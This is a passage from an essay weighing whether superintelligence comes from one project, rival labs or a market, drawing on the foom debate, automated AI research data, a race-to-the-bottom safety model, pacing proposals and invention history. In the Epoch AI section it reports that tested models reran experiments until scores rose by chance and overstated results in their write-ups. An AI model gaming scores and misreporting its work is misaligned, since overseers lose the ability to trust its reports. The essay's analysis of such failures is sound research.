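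Yudkowsky replied that AIs might have little to trade, because one AI's knowledge might take a form that a differently designed AI couldn't use. He also thought Hanson's history covered too narrow a range of cases. Farmers and factory workers had roughly the same brains, so the record of economic growth covers only periods when tools improved while minds stayed the same. The nearest example of minds improving is the evolution of humans, which produced one species that surpassed all the others without trading with them. Finally, he argued that an AI that could improve itself internally would get the benefits of specialisation and exchange without having to share them.

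In 2017 Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from Google DeepMind, as evidence for this view. It started with only the rules and, after three days of playing against itself, beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. DeepMind hadn't bought any Go knowledge from other firms or even used records of human games. Hanson answered that Go is a narrow task and that success at it doesn't show how much content a general mind needs.

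Since then, both have been right about some things:

- **Learning or assembled content.** Yudkowsky was closer on method. In 2008 Hanson spoke up for Cyc, a project in which people typed in common-sense facts by hand, and simple learning methods with a lot of computing power have since done far better than that approach. But language models learn from text that millions of people wrote, so Hanson was right that a general system would need a vast amount of content from outside the project.
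- **Big insights or small ones.** This point goes to Hanson. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by about a factor of three a year, and that this is largely due to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs. However, one company can find and stack up hundreds of small improvements by itself, so the finding doesn't require a market.
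- **Whether progress transfers.** Mostly Hanson. Nobody can lift a skill out of one company's model and slot it into another's, as Yudkowsky expected. But methods spread easily through papers and people who change jobs, and developers can train a model on another model's answers.
- **How small a project could be.** Clearly Hanson. The computing power in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year for a decade, so the leaders today are giant companies that depend on the rest of the economy for chips, power and money. No frontier developer has left the others far behind.

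None of this tests Yudkowsky's central claim, which was about what happens once AI does most of the work of improving AI. Both of them would have predicted roughly what happened in a decade when humans did that work. The relevant evidence has only begun to appear in the past year.

### Is the loop running inside laboratories?

OpenAI now publishes figures on how much of its research its agents do. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that it had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028.

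EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results of a second report, from November. OpenAI estimated that in October, agents completed without human help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Between August and mid-October, agents completed 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

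These figures probably overstate how fast the agents themselves are improving. Researchers choose what to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed. They may have learned which jobs agents are good at.

Completing a project is also much harder than completing a task, because failures compound over a series of tasks, as they do over an orchestrator's handoffs. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time would complete five tasks in a row unaided only about 2% of the time. People currently make up for these failures by intervening. In the September report, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' output.

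*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether agents could do a whole project. Two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. Each got 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. For comparison, the researchers picked SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

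Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slow training, and it seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to. Fable 5's method produced no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and both overstated the results in their write-ups. A laboratory that relied on such agents would need people to check all their work, which would remove much of the benefit.

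Newer models did better, apparently because they had picked up SDPO from their training data. GPT-6 Astra seems to have rebuilt part of it, though its version still didn't match the original. The experimenters had to treat this as contamination, but it is also an example of a spillover. Once somebody publishes a method, any company's later models can learn about it by training on the paper.

The test covers one invention and two models that are no longer the newest, so it can't show that automated research is far away. It does suggest that the missing ability is judgement about which ideas are worth pursuing and whether they have worked. OpenAI's researchers have a similar complaint about their agents, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). They said that people came up with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but that OpenAI's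 coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for the initial training of that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

AI can speed up research without doing it alone, though. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an eleven-week study of this effect at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR found that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. Faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI.

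If AI assistance doubles the pace of AI progress, it must more than double the amount of research work. Linch (2026) explains in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that AI assistance speeds up only the research part of AI development and doesn't by itself supply more chips or data. For example, if progress rises with the square root of research work when computing power is fixed, doubling the pace would take four times as much research work.

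Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the current pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Both are right to take seriously the possibility that the explosion has started, but that depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Better tools might have raised the growth rate once, after which it would stay at the new level (the exponential row of the table), or each improvement might be raising it further (the hyperbolic row). A single doubling can't show which is happening, because the two look nearly the same at the beginning.

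The study also bears on spillovers. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Yudkowsky expected a leading project to do this. A developer can also use its best model for research before outsiders have access to it, as The Rundown AI notes, and rivals can't train on the answers of a model they can't query. In the toy model, both practices lower s just as growth may be speeding up.

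Against this view, at least two companies now report that AI is doing a growing share of their research. A project trying to pull ahead would face rivals whose research is also accelerating, and the size of its initial lead would matter much more than it did when people wrote all the code.

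## The view that a few deliberate rivals build it because none can stop

On this view, several companies that each set out to build superintelligence could reach it within months of each other. These frontier developers (companies that train models at or near the highest current level of ability) keep going because each expects the others to continue if it stops. They may end up moving at a pace, and perhaps reaching a result, that none of them would have chosen.

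### Intending to build it and controlling the result

The developers are open about their aims. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying the company is aiming for "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". It also notes that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher is a more concrete sign of the same intention. The claim that nobody decided to build very capable AI is therefore false of these companies.

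But a company can intend to build something without controlling how it turns out. Bidders at an auction choose their own bids but not the final price, which may be far higher than any of them wanted to pay. Similarly, every developer can decide to build superintelligence without any of them deciding how soon it arrives or how much testing it gets first.

Many of the people involved say they dislike the current pace. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing everyone down together. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models and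 that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him (Parekh 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had opposed the idea two days earlier. Agreeing in public is easy and makes a company look responsible. Still, it would be odd for so many people to complain about a pace they had freely chosen.

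### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, explain how rivals can end up somewhere none of them wants to be. Their model, which the journal *AI and Society* published in 2016, has n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Chance gives each team an ability c between 0 and µ. The team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

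c − s,

and the team with the highest score wins outright. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams compete with µ and e both set to 1, and neither knows how able it or its rival is. If both choose complete safety (a level of 1), each has a 50% chance of winning, and the winner's AI always works. If one team cuts its safety to 0.8 while the other stays at 1, it will win 68% of the time. Its AI works only 80% of the time, but its chance of winning with an AI that works still rises from 50% to 54%. The other team has the same incentive, so both keep cutting safety until they reach 0.5.

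At that point each team still wins half the time, but a winning team's AI works only half the time, so each team's chance of success has fallen to 25%. The chance of disaster has risen from zero to 50%. Both teams would gain by returning to complete safety together, but a team that returned alone would win only 12.5% of the time.

The general formula comes from comparing the costs and benefits of a tiny cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. It also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n. The two balance when

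s = µ / (en),

or at complete safety if this comes to more than 1. A larger number of teams therefore means less safety. Each team has a smaller chance of winning to begin with, so it has less to lose by gambling.

Information about rivals increases the risk of disaster. Suppose the two teams know that their abilities are 0.9 and 0.6. If the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 0.6, and the weaker team can only match that by dropping every precaution. At any higher level, the weaker team could win while still taking some precautions, and it would rather do that than let its rival succeed. The stronger team therefore chooses 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70%. If the weaker team's ability were 0.85 instead, the risk would be 95%.

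The table gives the average risk of disaster for µ = 1 and e = 1.

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own ability | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's ability | 67% | 83% |

Extra teams generally raise the risk, but they can lower it if ability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

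Spillovers make it less likely that one project will pull ahead, but they also keep the race close, and in this model the closest races are the most dangerous.

The numbers depend heavily on µ, which sets how much ability counts compared with cutting corners, and nobody knows the right value for real laboratories. If µ is 2 instead of 1, two teams that know nothing about anyone's ability both choose complete safety. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, also pointed out that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. A coding agent that deletes its customers' files is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so a team wouldn't lose the race by preventing this.

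More importantly, every team in the model is already committed to building the AI. The model can show how competition leads committed teams to take risks they would all rather avoid, but not that a real company has no choice about entering the race or staying in it.

### What happened when one company slowed down

Anthropic provided a small test of this view in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed training its next model. According to the details quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security that protects its parameters from theft. Amodei said no incident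 had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

The effect on when dangerous AI arrives is probably tiny. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and the number comes from the group's own forecasting. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI takes over more and more of AI research, and predicts when AI will reach milestones such as superintelligence and the full automation of coding. To estimate the effect of a policy, the forecasters calculate how far it delays these milestones under a wide range of assumptions and report the median.

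The answer is so small because Anthropic delayed only a training run, and its research continued. Its staff and existing models can spend the six weeks finding better training methods, which the next model will use. The company mostly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers had it been ready six weeks earlier. If that help would have made research 6% faster, for example, the company would lose about two and a half days of progress over six weeks.

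Amodei also announced a 14-day waiting period after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, during which the company won't use it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such rules in the AI Futures Project's model. A waiting period slows progress more than a single delay would because it applies to every new model, but research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a much stricter limit on the share of a company's computing power that can go to research on new capabilities.

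| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait for every new model | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 15% limit on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion (Larsen and Dean) |

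These estimates aren't independent, since they come from the same group or use its model. The model is also complicated. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in it, many of them hard to measure, against eight in METR's alternative. The exact number of days shouldn't be taken too seriously, but the ranking of the measures makes sense, because slowing research does much more than postponing one product of it.

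The two-to-three-day estimate is therefore weak evidence that a single company can't slow the race. It is small mainly because Anthropic continued its own research, and it would be small even if Anthropic had no rivals. A company that stopped its research would fall much further behind, and no frontier developer has tried that.

### Is a leading developer its own master?

The race model treats each team as a single decision-maker. Some critics of *AI 2027* think real companies depend too much on others to be modelled this way, and that AGI will come from an ecosystem of firms even if an intelligence explosion happens. A growing frontier developer spends more than it earns, so it has to keep raising money from investors, who can ask for influence in return. It also needs other companies' data centres and chips. Building its own data centres doesn't make it independent. When OpenAI began building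 them through its Stargate project, it became less dependent on Microsoft but more dependent on SoftBank for money and Oracle for servers.

Customers limit a developer too. A hospital or bank often can't do much with a model until other firms have adapted it to its work, and those firms want a share of the income. Competition also keeps prices down. The revenue forecast behind *AI 2027* had OpenAI charging $10,000 a month for an AI software engineer, which would be difficult with rivals less than a year behind. With less revenue, the company could buy fewer chips, and serving customers would take up many of them, leaving less computing power for the research that is supposed to drive an intelligence explosion.

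The critics are right that no developer can do this alone, but a developer can depend on suppliers without sharing the work of invention with them. A carmaker needs steel, for example, but designs the car itself. One company still deliberately trains the model that has most of the ability. The critics also accept that these constraints would weaken after a company had built superintelligence.

The constraints may not slow anyone down before then, either. Investors expect growth and customers want the best model, which gives developers reasons to hurry. If a developer does answer to its ecosystem, that helps explain why it might be unable to stop.

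The best-known case of a board trying to use its power only partly fits this reading. In November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board fired Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within a week. The board had the legal power to fire him but couldn't enforce its decision against the company's employees and main investor. However, the board said it had fired Altman for not being candid with its members, so the episode doesn't show what would happen to a board that ordered a slowdown with the chief executive's support.

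Chief executives seem to have more freedom. When Amodei delayed a major training run, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, according to a Reuters report cited in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's share price is weak evidence, and investors might react differently to a delay of a year. But some founders, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, hold a majority of the votes, so other shareholders can't outvote them.

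Governments can overrule all of the rival developers. In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's, as Parekh describes. This stopped sales rather than research, but it shows that a frontier developer can survive having its products off the market for weeks.

### Could they stop if they wanted to?

The claim that "none can stop" starts to sound like an excuse if a chief executive can delay a training run and see the share price go up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". If a pause is infeasible, competition leaves him no choice, but if he rejects it as undesirable, he is choosing to continue. He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely.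 Only the first concerns rivals. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, which implies he thinks the company could stop.

Amodei's broader defence is that Anthropic creates a "race to the top". When people join the company because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

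Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's strategy induces other companies to race towards superintelligence. He adds that, as Amodei concedes, a company can still lead by example from second place. The objection is good because each developer treats the race as a given, even though its rivals are partly reacting to its own decisions. In the race model, adding a third team to two others raises the risk from 50% to 67% when nobody knows anyone's ability. Amodei could fairly reply that the model leaves out safety research that all the teams can use, which is a large part of what Anthropic says it contributes.

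Others think the companies should do far more by themselves. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate and compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the right response is to stop the car. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, recommends pressing the laboratories to slow sharply or pause within 6 to 12 months without waiting for governments, which makes sense only if the laboratories are able to do so.

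China is the usual reason for thinking that the rivals can't stop. Amodei puts the American lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the lead in computing power matters more, and that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much as China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from or steal. If they are right, some of China's speed depends on American progress, and the United States would give up less by slowing down than it seems.

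Developers could also agree to limit training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers would promise not to train models past the limit until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but warns that companies would keep discovering better methods without using them. A company that broke the agreement could then very quickly reach the level it would have reached without it. Every member would know that the others could do this, so the agreement would need outside checks to survive.

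Much of the disagreement is about how long a slowdown has to last. If a few extra months of safety work would be enough, a leading company could probably take them and remain competitive, so it would be responsible if it chose not to. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. No company or country has a lead that long, so he thinks such a slowdown would probably require an international agreement. The claim that none can stop is therefore weak for a delay of weeks or months and much stronger for one of several years.

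## Whether past technologies came from many inventors or from single projects

Each of the three views has precedents in the history of technology. Rival inventors raced to invent the telephone, and Alexander Graham Bell filed for his patent on 14 February 1876, a few hours before Elisha Gray, as Brian Potter recounts in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* Engineers at dozens of mines improved the steam engine by copying one another. A single government project built the first atomic bomb. Because people can find examples to support any of these views, it matters how researchers chose their cases.

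### Simultaneous invention

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. According to Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable*, they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for these cases. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and that it doesn't depend on any one inventor.

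Robert Merton, another sociologist, developed the idea in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He thought a discovery becomes virtually inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He and his colleague Elinor Barber examined 264 multiple discoveries. Two people had made the discovery in 179 cases, three in 51, and four or more in 34. The law professor Mark Lemley made a stronger claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, writing that two or more teams independently invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time.

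These claims depend on what counts as the same invention. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented light bulbs in 1880, but Swan's early bulbs had thick carbon rods with low resistance, while Edison's had a thin filament with high resistance. For the same power, a bulb with a hundred times the resistance needs a tenth of the current, so the wires waste a hundredth as much energy. That made it affordable to light a whole district from one power station. Edison and Swan therefore invented the same thing only if the invention is defined as a glowing bulb rather than a practical lighting system.

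John Howells and Ron Katznelson accused Lemley of getting his facts wrong about Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others in *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011). Lemley replied in *Lemley Responds* (2011) that their paper was full of personal attacks and looked odd on closer inspection. Both sides can be right about the same case if they define the invention differently.

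"Simultaneous" is also a loose term. In about a third of Merton's cases, the discoveries were ten years or more apart. Historians can reasonably call these multiple discoveries, but two AI projects that reached superintelligence ten years apart would not be close rivals.

A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out every discovery that only one person made, so it can't show directly how common multiples are. The psychologist Dean Simonton, whose work Kelly (2010) describes, looked for a statistical pattern in such lists. Suppose that each possible discovery gets a random number of independent discoverers, with an average of λ. The share with exactly k discoverers is then

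P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

and there should be λ/3 times as many discoveries with three discoverers as with two. Merton's figures of 51 and 179 give a λ of about 0.85. In that case, 43% of possible discoveries would have no discoverer yet, 36% would have one and 21% would have more than one. So only 37% of the discoveries that people did make would be multiples. Fitting λ to the whole list instead raises the figure to 54%, which is still far from "almost all".

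Merton answered that many researchers drop a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it, so several others may have been close to a discovery credited to one person. That must happen often, but it is hard to check because people rarely publish work they abandoned.

Even a perfect list of simultaneous inventions would support only part of the case for superintelligence without a single maker. Bell and Gray each designed a whole telephone without needing the other. Simultaneous invention therefore suggests that if one AI company didn't build superintelligence, another soon would, as the rivals view holds. It isn't evidence about whether a thousand firms could build it in pieces. Merton also had an example of one very able person doing the work of many. He found at least 32 discoveries that the physicist Lord Kelvin shared with other people, and it took about thirty other scientists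 to match them.

### Two refutations in one month

A recent multiple discovery came from AI models. The logic problem 3-SAT is to decide whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster algorithms exist, but in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the exponential time hypothesis, which holds that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Many other results about how hard problems are to compute relied on it.

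OpenAI announced on 26 October 2026, in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, that its model had proved the hypothesis false. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. The model's algorithm takes roughly

2^(C · n · log log n / √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, so for large enough problems the exponent drops below cn, however small c is.

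A day later Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). One of its internal models had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, while writing 14 million tokens, or roughly ten million words. Anthropic describes OpenAI's work as independent and concurrent. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check.

The hypothesis had stood for 27 years. If two people picked dates at random from that period, they would have about a 0.2% chance of picking dates within ten days of each other. A common cause is much more likely. The two companies' models probably became good enough at around the same time, after learning from much the same mathematical literature. This closely fits Merton's account, and the models themselves were among the tools that had to accumulate first. But this is only one case, and people are more likely to hear about a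 problem that two companies solved than about one that a single company solved.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs by 28 October. Outsiders therefore had the result within two days, but they still lacked the ability to find it themselves because both models were internal. The achievement was also purely theoretical. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is just an exhaustive search for any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could hold.

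### How rivals improved furnaces and engines together

Collective invention is a better precedent for a market of AI services, because no single firm develops the technology alone. The economist Robert Allen introduced the term in 1983 for industries in which competing firms freely share how their equipment is designed and how well it works, and each makes small improvements to a common design. Nuvolari's *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001) describes Allen's original case and adds another.

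Allen studied ironmakers in Cleveland, in north-east England, between 1850 and 1875. The firms spent little on research, but when one built a new blast furnace, it told its competitors about the construction and results. The next firm could then make its furnace a little taller or hotter than the best so far. Over the period, furnaces grew from about 50 feet to 80 feet tall, and firms raised the temperature of the air they blew into them from about 600°F to 1,400°F. Both changes reduced the fuel needed to make a ton of iron.

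Nuvolari studies the steam engines that pumped water out of Cornwall's copper and tin mines. Coal was expensive there because it came by sea from Wales, so mine owners cared a great deal about an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could raise by one foot with a bushel (84 pounds) of coal. The best engines of the older Newcomen type reached about 10 million. James Watt's separate condenser, which he patented in 1769, raised this to 18 million and later to 26 million.

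Watt and his partner, Matthew Boulton, charged mines a third of what they saved on coal. A mine that would have spent £1,000 on coal with a duty of 10 million would spend about £385 with Watt's engine and pay the partners about £205. Mine owners liked this deal at first but later hated it. Watt's patent was so broad that it also blocked other people's improvements, including a new type of engine Jonathan Hornblower developed in 1781.

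The patent expired in 1800, but progress didn't resume at once. Owners enjoyed the savings and neglected their engines. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly journal, later known as *Lean's Engine Reporter*, that listed each engine's design, operating methods and duty. At about the same time, Richard Trevithick built the first high-pressure engine of the Cornish type and let others copy it. Between 1821 and the early 1840s, the average duty rose from 28 million to over 50 million, and the best engines' duty rose from 47 million to over 100 million. An engineer writing in 1844 found it difficult to say who had made the various improvements, or when.

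Cornish engineers took out only 14 of the 873 British steam engine patents granted between 1750 and 1852, although Nuvolari considers theirs the liveliest engineering community in the country. He credits the sharing of information with a marked acceleration in progress. Progress was slow in the decade after 1800, which supports him because it suggests that the end of Watt's monopoly wasn't enough by itself to speed it up. But the journal that engineers used to share information appeared at almost the same time as Trevithick's engine, so it is hard to separate the gains from sharing from those of a better starting design. Newcomen, Watt and Trevithick each supplied a basic design that many other engineers then refined.

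Nuvolari gives several reasons why these firms helped their competitors. Nobody had a good theory of steam engines, so engineers learned mostly by trial and error, and pooling results let them find better designs faster. Investors often held shares in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Engineers worked for many mines, one job at a time, and a published record of good engines brought them more work.

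AI developers also learn largely by trial and error, and public benchmarks resemble Lean's tables. Open-source programmers share improvements in a similar way. But Cornish mines used engines and didn't sell them, so a mine didn't lose customers when a neighbour's engine improved. A frontier developer that explains how it trained its best model helps competitors copy its product, so I expect much less sharing. Firms that use AI for other work, such as designing drugs or handling insurance claims, are more like the mines.

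### Projects that no market would have paid for

The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, or around $35 billion in today's money, and employed about 125,000 people at its peak. More than 80% of the money went to the sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, where physicists designed the bomb, received about 4%. The project tried several ways of making the material at once because nobody knew which would work.

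No company could have financed the atomic bomb by selling intermediate products. A bomb needs a critical mass of uranium or plutonium to sustain a chain reaction, so a half-finished project could not have produced a weaker bomb to sell. The only possible customer was a government, and it wanted the work kept secret.

The science behind the bomb was far less centralised. After chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, laboratories in several countries confirmed it within weeks, and Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all started some work on a bomb. The American project pulled ahead because it could pay for the factories. Its lead lasted four years, until the Soviet Union, helped by spies at Los Alamos, tested a copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949.

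Apollo was larger. It cost about $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, more than $250 billion in today's money, and NASA received more than 4% of federal spending in its peak year. Around 400,000 people worked on it, most of them at some 20,000 contractors and universities. These organizations helped build the Moon rocket, but NASA chose the overall design, decided what each contractor would make and paid for the work.

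A Moon landing brought prestige, which a government could use but a company couldn't sell. Once the landings had met their political aim, Congress cut the funding, and nobody landed on the Moon again for more than fifty years. Private firms paid for the parts of space technology that had customers. AT&T, for example, paid for its communications satellite Telstar in 1962, although the rocket that launched it was derived from a military missile.

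These two projects show that a single authority can build something far beyond what customers would fund. They are weaker evidence that such a project would build superintelligence, since AI has buyers long before it reaches that level.

### The chip industry's shared timetable

Computer chips came from rival inventors, but a large government project helped develop the industry. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, working at competing companies, each patented an integrated circuit in 1959. Apollo's guidance computer then needed so many that in 1963 the programme bought about 60% of the integrated circuits made in the United States. This government demand helped companies learn to make chips cheaply enough for other buyers.

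In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a pace he later revised to every two years. To keep this up, the industry had to coordinate its suppliers. A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals, wafers and testing equipment, mostly from different companies. These all have to be ready at about the same time, because a supplier that is two years early has nobody to sell to and one that is two years late delays everyone else.

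The American industry association published its first roadmap in the early 1990s, and companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined later in the decade. Each edition covered about the next fifteen years, listing what every part of the manufacturing process would need to achieve by which year and marking in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to reach. Companies competed to meet the targets, though nobody had to follow the plan. The last edition appeared in 2016.

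Many parties built modern chips, and none had all the necessary skills, but the industry did choose its direction and pace. Entry also became steadily harder, and the most expensive step ended up with very few companies despite a shared plan and a healthy market. More than twenty companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, and about three can now.

AI has no official roadmap, but scaling laws serve some of the same purposes. Researchers fitted these formulas to past training runs to estimate how much a model's predictions improve with more computing power and data. These estimates let chipmakers, power companies and investors prepare for models that nobody has trained yet.

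### Who produced the sudden jumps?

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports on AI Impacts' search for abrupt advances in 37 technological trends. The researchers measured each jump by how many years of progress it equaled at the earlier rate. For example, ships had slowly raised the speed of crossing the Atlantic to about 26 knots by 1919, when a converted bomber made the first non-stop flight, at 106 knots. AI Impacts (2015) counts that as 351 years of progress, because speeds had been rising by a little under a quarter of a knot a year.

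The size of a jump therefore depends on how fast progress was before it. The R-7 missile of 1957 travelled at about 10,000 knots, a far greater gain in speed, but it counts as a jump of only about 500 years because aeroplanes had been improving quickly in the meantime.

Grace found ten clear jumps of more than a hundred years of progress, and five moderate ones. The ten include the second transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1866, and the first nuclear weapons, which Grace (2015) had earlier estimated at about 6,000 years of progress in explosive power. Nine of the ten came from an organised effort to build one specific thing, usually funded by a government or a few rich backers. The exception was a superconductor that came from a race between university laboratories in 1987.

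This is weaker support than it first appears for the view that one project pulls ahead, because the researchers were looking for jumps, which collective invention rarely produces. Cornish engines, for example, more than doubled in efficiency through changes too small to register as a jump. Finding ten jumps in 37 trends also doesn't mean that about a quarter of technologies jump, because the researchers deliberately looked at trends where they thought they might find one.

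Some of the jumps also mattered less than their size suggests. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, was several times larger than any earlier ship and lost money carrying passengers. It later proved useful for laying the 1866 transatlantic telegraph cable.

In 2015 Grace gave several reasons why AI progress might jump, including that nobody has to build a factory to use a new algorithm. This reason is weaker now that developers need enormous data centres to train their best models, though a better algorithm can still run in an existing data centre.

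### Which kind of technology is AI?

Four features account for most of the difference between these cases.

| Feature | Cornish engines | Manhattan Project and Apollo | Computer chips | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of entry | A single mine could afford an engine | Only a rich state could pay | Low at first, now very high | Very high for frontier models, low for services that use them |
| Can people divide the work? | Yes: each new engine could test a small change | Yes, but only under a central plan | Yes, if all the steps are ready together | Training a model mostly no; research and applications yes |
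| Secrecy | Monthly publication | Strict, but spies got through | Public targets, private methods | Public products, increasingly private methods |
| A paying customer at each step | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

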